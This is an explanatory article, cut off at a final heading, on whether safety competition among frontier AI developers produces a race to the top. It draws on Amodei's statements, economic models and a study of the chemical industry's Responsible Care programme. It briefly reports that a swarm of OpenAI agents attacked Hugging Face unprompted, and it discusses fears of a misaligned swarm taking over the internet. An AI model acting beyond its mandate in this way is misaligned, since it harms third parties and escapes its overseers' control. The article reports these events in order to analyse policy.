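# Can competition on safety produce a race to the top among AI developers?

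## What is the claim that safety can produce a race to the top?

A race to the top is competition in which one firm's higher standard leads its rivals to raise theirs. In artificial intelligence (AI), the phrase is most closely associated with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. They claim that a developer can make safety a reason for customers, staff, investors or governments to prefer it, and that rivals will then have to become safer to keep up. The opposite is a race to the bottom, in which firms cut safety because rivals who cut it gain speed or sales. Few people doubt that AI developers face pressure to do this. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and make AI's risks more acute. People disagree about whether competition also pushes developers to become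 safer, and whether that effect is strong enough to matter.

The claim concerns frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. There have never been many. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in early 2025, Amodei said there had been three to five, all American, until the Chinese company DeepSeek caught up. In late 2026, Anthropic's main American competitors are Google, SpaceX (which owns the developer xAI) and OpenAI, which Amodei and Anthropic's other founders left at the end of 2020. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, largely because it had courted business customers early, but warned that the lead might not last. Chinese developers are close behind. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic said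 in October that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched its own Mythos models at exploiting software flaws.

Much of the evidence for and against the claim concerns safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they will then apply. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023 and rewrote it in 2026. The original rested on if-then commitments (Anthropic, 2026). For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to add stricter protections: filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic called each set of protections an AI Safety Level, after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens.

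### The claim in its makers' words

Amodei restated the strategy on 21 October 2026, in a reply on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin had criticised how Anthropic handled the backlash over its leaked draft of an AI safety bill. Amodei wrote that Anthropic can "raise the bar for the entire industry" by proving that a company can develop AI in a responsible way (reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). He supported this with a list of decisions that, by his account, had hurt the company commercially and made AI safer.

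A month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described several ways a race to the top is supposed to work. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Responsible practices attract the best staff, which leads rivals to match them. Detailed public analyses of risk improve society's oversight of the whole industry. Of these, only the contest for staff is competition in the ordinary sense. A rival can adopt a published technique because it is useful and free, whether or not it fears losing anything, and better oversight works through governments and public opinion.

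Amodei also gives the most detail about hiring. He writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in it. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and he compares the whole process to Adam Smith's invisible hand. His account is first-hand and describes something outsiders rarely see, but he has the most to gain from its being true, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies in the essay.

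Anthropic has made this claim for years, with varying confidence. In Time's *Inside Anthropic* (2024), Amodei argued that the way the company competes could start a race to the top, and the magazine pointed to the RSP as the means. In 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that within a few months of the RSP "the other companies all followed suit," though he added that Anthropic sometimes follows them. *Making AI systems you can rely on*, Anthropic's undated statement of company values, makes a stronger claim, that developers "must compete" to build the safest systems and that "the market agrees." In February 2026 Anthropic was more cautious. It described the race to the top as something it had hoped for, one of four ways the RSP might have an effect, and wrote that other companies had adopted "somewhat similar standards."

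In the October reply, as Mowshowitz reprinted it, Amodei wrote that the forces behind a race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company pursuing the strategy is at the frontier. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not leading, just less powerfully, so Constantin overstated the claim in reporting that it works only at the frontier. Even the weaker claim gives a safety-minded company a reason to build the most capable models it can, and Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field." Shaya Zarkesh, who left Anthropic in 2026, warned in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that if employees believe the world is safer with their company in front, they will find it easier to justify compromises on safety that keep it there.

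Some outsiders understand the race to the top differently. *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (2026) summarises it as building the most powerful AI first, so that a safety-conscious company sets the norms. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic's conduct shows that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead for safety research. Amodei rejects that reading, writing that the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Whatever Anthropic plans, the two claims need separate evidence, because a company could change its rivals' behaviour without having the most capable AI, and having it might not change their behaviour. CA23 calls the strategy deeply flawed but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

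### What "safety" covers

"Safety" covers several things, and sellers have different reasons for supplying each. The simplest is reliability, meaning that the model does what the user asked, gets its facts right and does not wreck the user's files. Unreliability harms the paying customer directly, so complaints come fast and a developer that ignores them loses business. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, made the commercial case for safety in *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, a December 2025 interview with WIRED. She said that nobody asks for a less safe product. The interview likens a developer that publishes its models' limits to a carmaker that publishes crash tests. The commercial case is surely right for reliability.

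Customers also want privacy, but it can conflict with other kinds of safety. Anthropic once decided to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which it keeps no copy of what a business customer sends to the model, and then reversed the decision. Zarkesh counts the original decision among the safety policies that gave way to competitive pressure. Keeping no records protects customers' privacy, but it also leaves a developer with less to search for signs that someone is using its model to plan an attack.

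Protections against misuse may leave the buyer worse off. Filters that stop a terrorist from getting help with a pathogen will also sometimes block a biologist doing legitimate work. According to Constantin, Dario Amodei said in October that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's filters are and that rivals sometimes use this strictness to sell against the company. The filters protect the possible victims of an attack, who have no part in the sale.

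Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals that neither its developer nor its user chose, and that people cannot reliably stop it. In summer 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that act on their own over many steps) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei noted that the economic damage was minimal, but worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could take over the entire internet. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's filing for its stock-market listing warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." A customer would bear only a tiny share of the harm from such a catastrophe, and so has little private reason to pay extra to prevent it. So proof that the market rewards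 reliable models is only weak evidence that it rewards controllable ones.

### Where the chain can break

For one company's safety to make the whole industry safer by way of competition, six things have to hold.

1. The leader is in fact safer than its rivals. CA23 thinks that Anthropic's models are obviously less misaligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways. Amodei, for his part, acknowledges that incidents like the one at Hugging Face, though less severe, have happened at Anthropic too.

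2. Outsiders can tell. This is hard even for insiders. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it was sometimes unsure whether its own models had passed the danger thresholds in the RSP. They did well enough on quick biology tests that the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet the tests could not show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the results came in.

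3. Somebody with something to give rewards the safer company: buyers with orders, staff with their labour, investors with capital, governments with contracts or trust. These groups want different things, and evidence about one does not carry over to another.

4. Rivals lose something by not following. A reward for the leader is not enough. In a fast-growing market a rival can leave the cautious customers to Anthropic and still prosper by serving everybody else.

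5. Rivals copy the substance and not only the form. A policy document is cheap to imitate, while the testing staff, the filters and the willingness to delay a release are expensive. By Anthropic's own account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted "broadly similar" frameworks within months, but only "some companies" put in comparable filters against bioweapons.

6. The pressure reaches the least safe developer, or else the law does. Anthropic does not appear to expect example alone to manage this. In June 2026 Amodei called for binding regulation on the model of the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that oversees aircraft safety, with compulsory technical testing of frontier models.

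Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, distinguishes between creating pressure to be safer and making sure that nobody acts unsafely, which is the distinction that matters most for the last of these conditions. Adler accepts that competition brings some improvement. When a model proves untrustworthy, customers complain, the developer hurries out a fix, and other developers with the same fault come under pressure to fix theirs. But this leaves what Adler calls the adoption problem of getting every relevant developer to adopt practices that are safe enough. Meta, for example, published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic's. Adler concludes that a race to the top also needs regulation to raise the minimum standard, and adds that Anthropic has not, to Adler's knowledge, claimed otherwise.

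Suppose that four developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, that a fifth has a 10 per cent chance, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 17 per cent. If a race to the top halves the risk at the four safer developers but leaves the fifth unchanged, the total falls only to about 13.5 per cent. Reducing only the fifth developer's risk, to 2 per cent, would lower the total to less than 10 per cent.

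In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a political objection, agreeing with Amodei about the race to the bottom but asking why an industry caught in one should police itself at all. Amodei's proposed standard, however, is only that AI poses less overall risk than it would if Anthropic did not exist. The strategy could meet that standard without solving Adler's adoption problem, as long as the extra speed Anthropic adds to the field does not cancel out the reduction in risk.

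### Why other industries are relevant

Safety frameworks have existed only since 2023, so there is only a short record by which to judge the claim. Firms in other industries have competed over safety, pollution and working conditions for decades, and researchers have compared those that adopted a higher standard with those that did not. Anthropic's leaders also draw comparisons with other industries. Amodei likens frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy and can kill many people if badly designed or operated. In the September essay, he argued for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, citing banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees.

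The comparisons are loose in some important ways. Carmakers and chemical firms could take years to catch up with a better competitor, and the public could often wait. Amodei believes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. At that pace, a standard that needed five years to spread would arrive many generations late. There are also only a handful of frontier AI developers. They hire from the same pool and can watch one another closely, so a good practice may spread faster than it would among thousands of factories. But a single holdout is a large part of the industry, and with so few similar firms to compare, it is hard to separate the leader's influence from other causes.

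A driver who pays more for a car with a good crash-test rating is buying protection for the people inside it. That makes car safety a fair guide to reliability in AI, which also benefits the customer, but a poor one to bioweapons or loss of control, which could harm people who never used the product. Pollution is a closer comparison, since the people who live downwind of a factory are mostly not its customers. But damage from pollution has usually been local or slow enough for a government to step in afterwards, which might not be possible in a catastrophe of the kind that Anthropic describes to its investors.

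## When does economic theory predict that a safer product makes rivals safer?

The standard economic model of competition on quality goes back to Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen in 1978 and to Avner Shaked and John Sutton in 1982. If safety counts as a kind of quality, the model predicts that when one firm becomes safer, its rival will follow part of the way and then stop, because catching up completely would wipe out the rival's profits.

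### Following without catching up

Two firms sell products that differ only in how safe they are. All buyers prefer more safety, but some care about it much more than others. How much a buyer values safety is measured by a number θ, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across buyers. A buyer who pays a price p for a product with safety s gains θs − p, and anyone who would lose on both products buys neither. The firms choose their safety levels first, then their prices. Safety costs them nothing, and buyers can see it.

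The leader's safety is fixed at 1, which the rival cannot exceed, and the rival's safety is s. If the leader charges P and the rival charges p, buyers with θ above (P − p)/(1 − s) choose the leader, those between p/s and that point choose the rival, and the rest buy nothing. Each firm sets its most profitable price given the other's, which leads to P = 2(1 − s)/(4 − s) and p = s(1 − s)/(4 − s). The rival sells to a share 1/(4 − s) of all buyers, so its profit is s(1 − s)/(4 − s)². Its profit is zero if it offers no safety, because nobody will pay for its product, and also if it matches the leader, because the products are then identical and the firms undercut each other until the price is zero. The rival's profit is highest at s = 4/7. *A Comment on a Model of Vertical Product Differentiation* (Choi and Shin, 1992) showed that this ratio of the rival's safety to the leader's is exact and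 that the rival's price is 2/7 of the leader's.

| | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 4/7 |
| Price | 1/4 | 1/14 |
| Share of all buyers | 7/12 | 7/24 |
| Profit | 7/48 | 1/48 |

If the leader improves by 10 per cent, to 1.1, the rival's best choice also rises by 10 per cent, from about 0.57 to 0.63. This is a race to the top, but the gap between them widens from 0.43 to 0.47. The rival chooses to be less safe than the leader, even though safety is free, because it can charge a price above zero only if its product differs from the leader's.

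The leader also benefits from the gap. If the rival moved up to 0.8, the leader's profit would fall by almost half, from about 0.146 to 0.078. A firm that wanted only profit would therefore not help its rival catch up. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that competitors can use, which fits the model only if the company wants something besides profit or benefits from publishing in some other way, such as by attracting staff.

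These results assume that buyers pay only for safety, but an AI model is useful even if it is unsafe. Suppose every buyer values the product at 1/2 without any safety. Every buyer then buys from one of the two firms, and the rival does best by offering no safety. It charges 1/3 and sells to the third of buyers who care least about safety, while the leader charges 2/3 and sells to the rest. If the leader becomes safer still, the rival continues to offer no safety.

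A safer product is more likely to make rivals safer if the products also differ in other ways. One AI model may write better code, for example, while another fits more easily into a company's existing software. If buyers all value safety equally but disagree about which product otherwise suits them, a rival can match the leader's safety without starting a price war. In a simple economic model of this case, two equally safe firms earn 1/2 each, while a firm whose product is 0.3 less safe than the other's earns about 0.41. The less safe firm will close the gap if the added safety costs less than the profit it would recover.

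The rival would have wanted to raise its safety standard even without a leader. In this version of the model, an extra unit of safety is worth slightly less to a rival that has fallen behind (0.30 instead of 0.33), because it has fewer customers to sell the improvement to. Demand from buyers raises the rival's standard, and the leader's example adds nothing unless it makes safety cheaper to copy or persuades buyers to care about safety.

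### When safety costs money

According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a company that develops AI responsibly has to pay for testing and research, may lose the advantage of being first, and may have to turn down lucrative work, such as facial recognition that threatens civil liberties. All three authors were at OpenAI when they wrote the paper.

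Suppose the rival in the original two-firm model must spend 0.02 per unit of safety, however many customers it has. Its best safety level falls from 0.57 to about 0.44. The rival still improves when the leader does, but if each further step is more expensive than the last, a 10 per cent improvement by the leader leads to an improvement of less than 10 per cent by the rival. If the leader publishes its techniques, the rival's costs fall and its best safety level rises back towards 0.57, but not past it.

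Other safeguards cost money on every sale. A filter that checks each question and answer, for example, uses computing power each time. The safer firm then has to charge more to break even, and it can no longer count on earning more than its rival.

### When buyers cannot see it

In 1970 George Akerlof used the example of used cars to explain how a market can be destroyed when sellers know which cars are "lemons" and buyers don't. The same can happen with safety. Suppose a safe model costs 2 more to supply than an unsafe one, and buyers would pay 3 more for it if they could tell the two apart. If they know only that half the models on sale are safe, they will pay an extra 1.5 for any of them. The safe developer then loses 0.5 on every sale, while the unsafe one gains 1.5. Once the safe developer stops selling safe models, buyers have no reason to pay extra, even though both sides would have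 gained from trading safe models.

Reputation can solve this problem for reliability, because customers discover faults as they use a product. But customers can't judge some qualities even after using the product. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni called products with such qualities credence goods. Their best-known example is repair work, where the customer often can't tell whether the repair was necessary. Protection against misuse is similar, because a company that has used a model for a year without incident doesn't know whether the filters stopped an attack or nobody tried one. Askell and colleagues compare AI with aviation software, which passengers can't evaluate either. Outside auditors might supply the missing information if buyers could trust them.

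Some buyers can check a product's safety themselves, but checking takes effort. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who deal with the same developer repeatedly and bear a small cost each time they check its product. If users check every time and leave as soon as they find something unsafe, an unsafe developer makes one sale instead of many, so safety can be more profitable even without fines. But a user who meets only safe developers can avoid the cost of checking by stopping, and once enough users stop, cutting safety becomes profitable again. In the model, safe AI came into wide use only when the penalty for unsafe products exceeded the extra cost of safety and users still checked occasionally. The model also assumes that a check always reveals whether the product is safe, which is reasonable for a chatbot's mistakes but not for its filters against bioweapons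 requests.

### When the harm falls on someone else

Even perfect information would not be enough to protect people who are not customers, such as the victims of a bioweapon. If buyers bear only a tenth of the harm, they will pay only a tenth as much to prevent it, while the cost of preventing it stays the same. In the two-firm model, the cost of 0.02 that lowered the rival's safety from 0.57 to 0.44 would then make any safety unprofitable for it. Competition doesn't correct this, because customers don't reward a firm for spending more to protect other people. Liability law can correct it by making the firm pay for the harm, and so can regulation. Askell and colleagues note that Microsoft called for rules on facial recognition that would require every company to invest in safeguards.

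### Selling to businesses that bear the risk

Frontier developers sell much of their output to other businesses, which build it into their products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines how much safety such a market supplies. In the paper's setup, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. For instance, travel agencies might use the model to run chatbots, and a chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agency, not the provider, suffers any fine and the damage to its reputation. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over the price of access. The firms then decide how much safety training to add before they compete for customers.

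The provider invests in safety even though accidents cost it nothing, because firms will pay more for a model that causes them less trouble. But it may invest too little, because bargaining leaves part of the benefit with the firms. In Tsoy's equations, the provider's training and the firms' own are also substitutes, so the final level of safety is the higher of what the firms would reach by themselves and what the provider's training achieves alone. Until the provider passes the firms' own target, its improvements save them work but don't raise the final level of safety.

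The competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from the others. With five firms selling fairly similar products (a similarity of 0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), a cut in one firm's accident costs raises that firm's profit about 2.3 times as much as it raises the industry's total profit. However, each firm's safety target falls as the number of firms grows, because each has less profit to protect.

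The assumption that accidents cost the provider nothing looks doubtful, because developers do suffer when their models misbehave. Tsoy tests it in an appendix. If the law moves some of the existing costs from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and nobody's profit or investment in safety changes. New liability that adds to the total cost raises investment if safety training can prevent most of the new costs. It lowers investment if the new costs are mainly unavoidable, since they then shrink the business that safety would protect. The results therefore depend on the total cost of accidents but not on who in the supply chain pays it, provided that someone does and that the provider and firms can bargain freely over both the fee and the firms' own safety work. Neither side has a reason to prevent harm to outsiders that nobody has to pay for, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic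 risks.

The important case for a race to the top is competition among several providers. Tsoy only sketches this case, and concludes that fees would fall while investment in safety stayed the same. But the sketch assigns customers to providers before any provider has chosen a level of safety, so a provider can't win customers by being safer. Safety differentiation relies on winning customers that way, so the result is weak evidence against it.

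### When speed wins the market

In the models so far, no firm gains anything by being early. In "Racing to the precipice", a well-known model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, being first is all that matters. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each developer has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which represents its chance of avoiding disaster. Its score is its capability minus its safety. The developer with the highest score wins, and if the winner causes a disaster, everyone gets nothing.

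Suppose that the leader has a capability of 1.0, its rival has 0.8, and coming second is worth nothing. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, it would score 1.0 minus 0.3, or 0.7, and the rival could beat it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1. The leader is secure only if its safety level is at most 0.2, because the rival could then at best match its score of 0.8, by abandoning safety altogether. The winner's safety is therefore equal to its lead, and in this case the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With a lead of 0.6 it would be 40 per cent. This gives some support to the idea that a safety-minded company should try to be well ahead, but a narrow lead allows very little safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that openness can increase the danger by letting developers learn more about each other's capabilities.

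The threat of a shared catastrophe need not hold everyone back, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its two players race however large the catastrophe would be, because they lose so much by coming second. The value of being first therefore matters a great deal, and Askell and colleagues treat it as an open question. Companies that enter a market late can learn from the leader's mistakes and use its research, and if the advantage of being first is small, so is the pressure to cut safety.

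Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a numerical model of a race among three labs. Each lab divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and research to make its models more capable. A lab that reaches AI surpassing the best human experts sooner is more likely to win a commercial prize, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. Each lab takes account of only a third of the risk it adds. The starting point, a race that lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These figures illustrate the model and are not estimates of the real danger.

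Comparisons between the cases are more informative. A common limit on capability research, set in the labs' joint interest, would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 per cent. If the labs chose separately but the prize didn't depend on speed, the risk would be 12 per cent. Most of the risk in the baseline therefore comes from the contest for the prize.

When one lab slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize for winning is large enough compared with what every surviving lab keeps, win or lose. With N labs, the prize must be more than N(N − 2) times that amount. This threshold is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 15 for five, and below it the others speed up. Restraint is therefore less likely to spread when there are more labs. With three labs and Gan's baseline figures, rivals don't react to a small slowdown and only partly match a large one.

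The model also bears on Amodei's argument that rivals benefit when Anthropic publishes safety techniques. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive at every lab, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs kept the same pace. But in the model they respond by racing faster, so the risk falls only to 66 per cent. Sharing techniques still reduces risk, but the faster race cancels about a quarter of the benefit. Customers have no influence on the labs' choices in this model, so it cannot be used to estimate how much demand for safety would slow the labs down.

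Askell and colleagues see the pressure to cut safety as a problem of collective action: all the companies would prefer a world in which everyone took care, but each is tempted to be the exception. They name five things that make cooperation more likely:

- trust between developers
- large shared gains if all cooperate
- small losses for a company that cooperates alone
- small gains for a company that cheats
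- large shared losses if everybody cheats

When safety differentiation works, a company that cooperates alone loses less, because the customers it attracts make up for some of what it gives up. But it does little to reduce the gains from cheating. An agreement between the companies might reduce them, but Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of breaking antitrust law may deter companies from making one. In 2024 Anthropic asked US regulators to say what cooperation on safety the law allows.

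### How people behave in a race

These models mostly assume that players work out their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people actually played. The game comes from a model in *To regulate or not* (Han and others, 2019), in which safe development is slower and costs more. The researchers recruited 471 people online, and the main analysis included 338 of them, in 172 pairs.

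Each player ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a game lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had gone furthest at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

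At the end, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. This risk was the only drawback of choosing Unsafe, which paid more in every round whatever the other player did. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up in which language models play the same game, makes this explicit. Even in the 90 per cent group, choosing Unsafe occasionally was attractive, because against someone who always chose Safe, one Unsafe move in nine rounds was enough to win the whole prize, with only a 10 per cent risk of losing it.

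Players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent of the time in the 60 and 90 per cent groups. Before the experiment, the researchers had registered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60. They found no difference (Cohen's d, a measure of effect size, was −0.03, and even 0.2 counts as small). Players' taste for risk, which the researchers measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they behaved either. The 10 per cent group did differ from the others, with a d of a little over 0.3, but the researchers added it later, and 69 per cent of its players were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. The difference in play was not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

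The clearest pattern, found in exploratory analysis, was that players copied each other. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the other player had chosen Unsafe as after a Safe choice. Safe choices likewise tended to bring Safe replies, which is the closest the experiment came to a race to the top. But some pairs were more reckless than others throughout, and the result is weaker after allowing for that. For players who had just chosen Safe themselves, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.9 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move in the main analysis. In the type of analysis that the researchers had registered in advance, they were only 1.3 times as high, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

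The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for the player's first move (p = 0.048 with it and 0.113 without). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

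Fernández Domingos and Han have some evidence that recklessness spreads between players, and perhaps that caution does too. But every player in their experiment had a rival, so it can't show what people would have done without one. A risky choice endangered only the player who made it, not bystanders, and the stakes were a few pounds. No customer rewarded a Safe choice, so the experiment did not test whether selling safety works.

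### Convergence, a lasting gap or a race to the bottom

Economic theory predicts that rivals will converge on a higher safety standard when buyers can see how safe a product is, value safety about equally, and are themselves protected by the safety they pay for. Rivals must also be able to copy the leader's improvements cheaply and quickly, and products must differ in other ways so that matching the leader's safety doesn't start a price war. Reliability is the kind of AI safety that comes closest to meeting these conditions. It is also the kind that rivals would have the most reason to improve even without a leader.

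A lasting gap in safety between the leader and its rival is likely when buyers can see how safe each product is but value safety differently. The rival serves the buyers who care least about safety. It may still improve as the leader does, but it won't catch up. Privacy could develop this way, with banks and hospitals paying for strict guarantees that most other customers would rather not pay for.

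Theory predicts a race to the bottom when the reward for arriving first is large, the contest is close, and the harm is hidden from buyers or falls mostly on others. Loss of control fits these conditions better than any other safety problem, and it is also the danger that most concerns people who hope for a race to the top. A safety leader could still help by making precautions cheaper for rivals to copy, which doesn't depend on customers. But the models of Gan and of Bashir and colleagues suggest that the larger gains would come from common limits on speed and penalties for unsafe products, which a company can't impose on its rivals by competing with them.

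## Did voluntary environmental programmes make industries cleaner?

Since the 1980s, trade associations and governments have set up hundreds of voluntary environmental programmes, in which firms promise to do more than the law requires. These programmes are an imperfect test of the race to the top, because members adopt a shared standard rather than chase a leader. But they do show whether firms that accept a higher standard then change their behaviour. Researchers can also use public pollution records to compare thousands of factories, including many owned by firms that never joined.

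### The chemical industry's code

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Most people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a well-run company could do little on its own to improve its reputation. In 1989 the industry's American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to take part.

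Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified procedures for companies to have but set no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to remove any company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never expelled one. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Antitrust law restricts how competitors may punish each other, and a trade association depends on its members' fees.

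The pressure increased over time. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002) that the board gave members until the end of 1999 to adopt every practice. In 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the codes and share the ranking with the members but not the public. Some companies reportedly resigned because of the pressure to improve.

### Members compared with non-members

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register in which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 factories and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the factories.

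The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, based on the size of spill that triggers emergency action. That threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for the mildest, so a pound of the most toxic counted 5,000 times as much. They then calculated how much pollution to expect from a factory of a given size in a given branch of the industry, and scored each factory by how far its pollution was above or below that level. Without this step, a company that made industrial gases would have looked better managed than one that made artificial fibres, because making those gases causes few emissions.

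Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than non-members in the same branches of the industry when the programme began. In King and Lenox's main model, they also improved more slowly afterwards. The difference was not statistically significant in a second model, which compares each company with itself over time. But that model is a weak test because its estimate depends entirely on the few companies that joined or left. King and Lenox are cautious about saying that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it didn't speed it up.

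Over the same ten years, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, members kept cutting emissions at their earlier pace, while non-members sped up. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have done more to improve companies outside it, by drawing critics' attention to them. That would differ from the usual idea of a race to the top, because the firms that adopted the standard were not the ones whose progress sped up. Other things also changed around 1990, including a much stricter Clean Air Act, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

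To explain the members' slow progress, King and Lenox argue that an industry code can act as a "smoke screen." Without a code, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. When the companies all belong to the same programme, outsiders have more trouble telling poor performers from good ones. A poor performer can also cite its membership after an accident as evidence that it took care. The companies with the most to hide therefore have a strong reason to join. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, which fits this account, but companies that struggled to cut pollution may instead have joined to learn how.

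### Who chose to join

Selection bias arises when the firms that join a programme already differ from the others in ways that affect the result. Suppose that Responsible Care had no effect, and that some factories can easily cut their pollution by 8 per cent a year while others manage only 4 per cent. If the slower factories make up three-quarters of members' factories but only a quarter of non-members', members will average 5 per cent a year and non-members 7 per cent. The programme will look harmful although it did nothing. Even if it had helped every member to cut an extra 1 per cent a year, members would still lag behind non-members. The bias runs the other way if the first firms to join were going to clean up anyway.

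Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove this bias by using the fact that a company joins as a whole, while each of its factories has its own pollution record. In their example, if regulators or neighbours press Dow Chemical to clean up a factory in New Jersey, the company will find Responsible Care cheaper or more useful and is more likely to join. Its factory in Louisiana then becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana, which makes it fairer to compare with non-members. Economists call this an instrumental-variable method, and one of the instruments was the share of emissions at a company's other factories that came under strict federal technology rules.

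Their draft covered 1,523 firms and 2,735 factories from 1988 to 2001. On average, membership did not reduce pollution intensity, which they measured as pollution per employee because they had no output figures. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised the toxicity-weighted intensity of air pollution by 7 to 9 per cent.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's estimates were higher when they published the study in 2013, covering 1,759 firms and 3,278 factories. Membership raised a factory's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent and its pollution intensity by 15.1 per cent. Factories in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase in pollution equalled roughly four years of cuts.

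In the draft, correcting for selection had moved the results in Responsible Care's favour, because the firms that joined were mainly those that found pollution hard to cut, but not enough to show a benefit. The correction depends on the assumption that pressure on the factory in New Jersey affects pollution in Louisiana only by making the company join. If Dow responded by moving dirty production to Louisiana, the resulting pollution would be wrongly blamed on the programme. The researchers tested this assumption statistically, but such tests can't rule out every failure of this kind. The change from 7–9 per cent to about 15 per cent is another reason not to rely on the exact figure.

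### Fewer accidents and a better name

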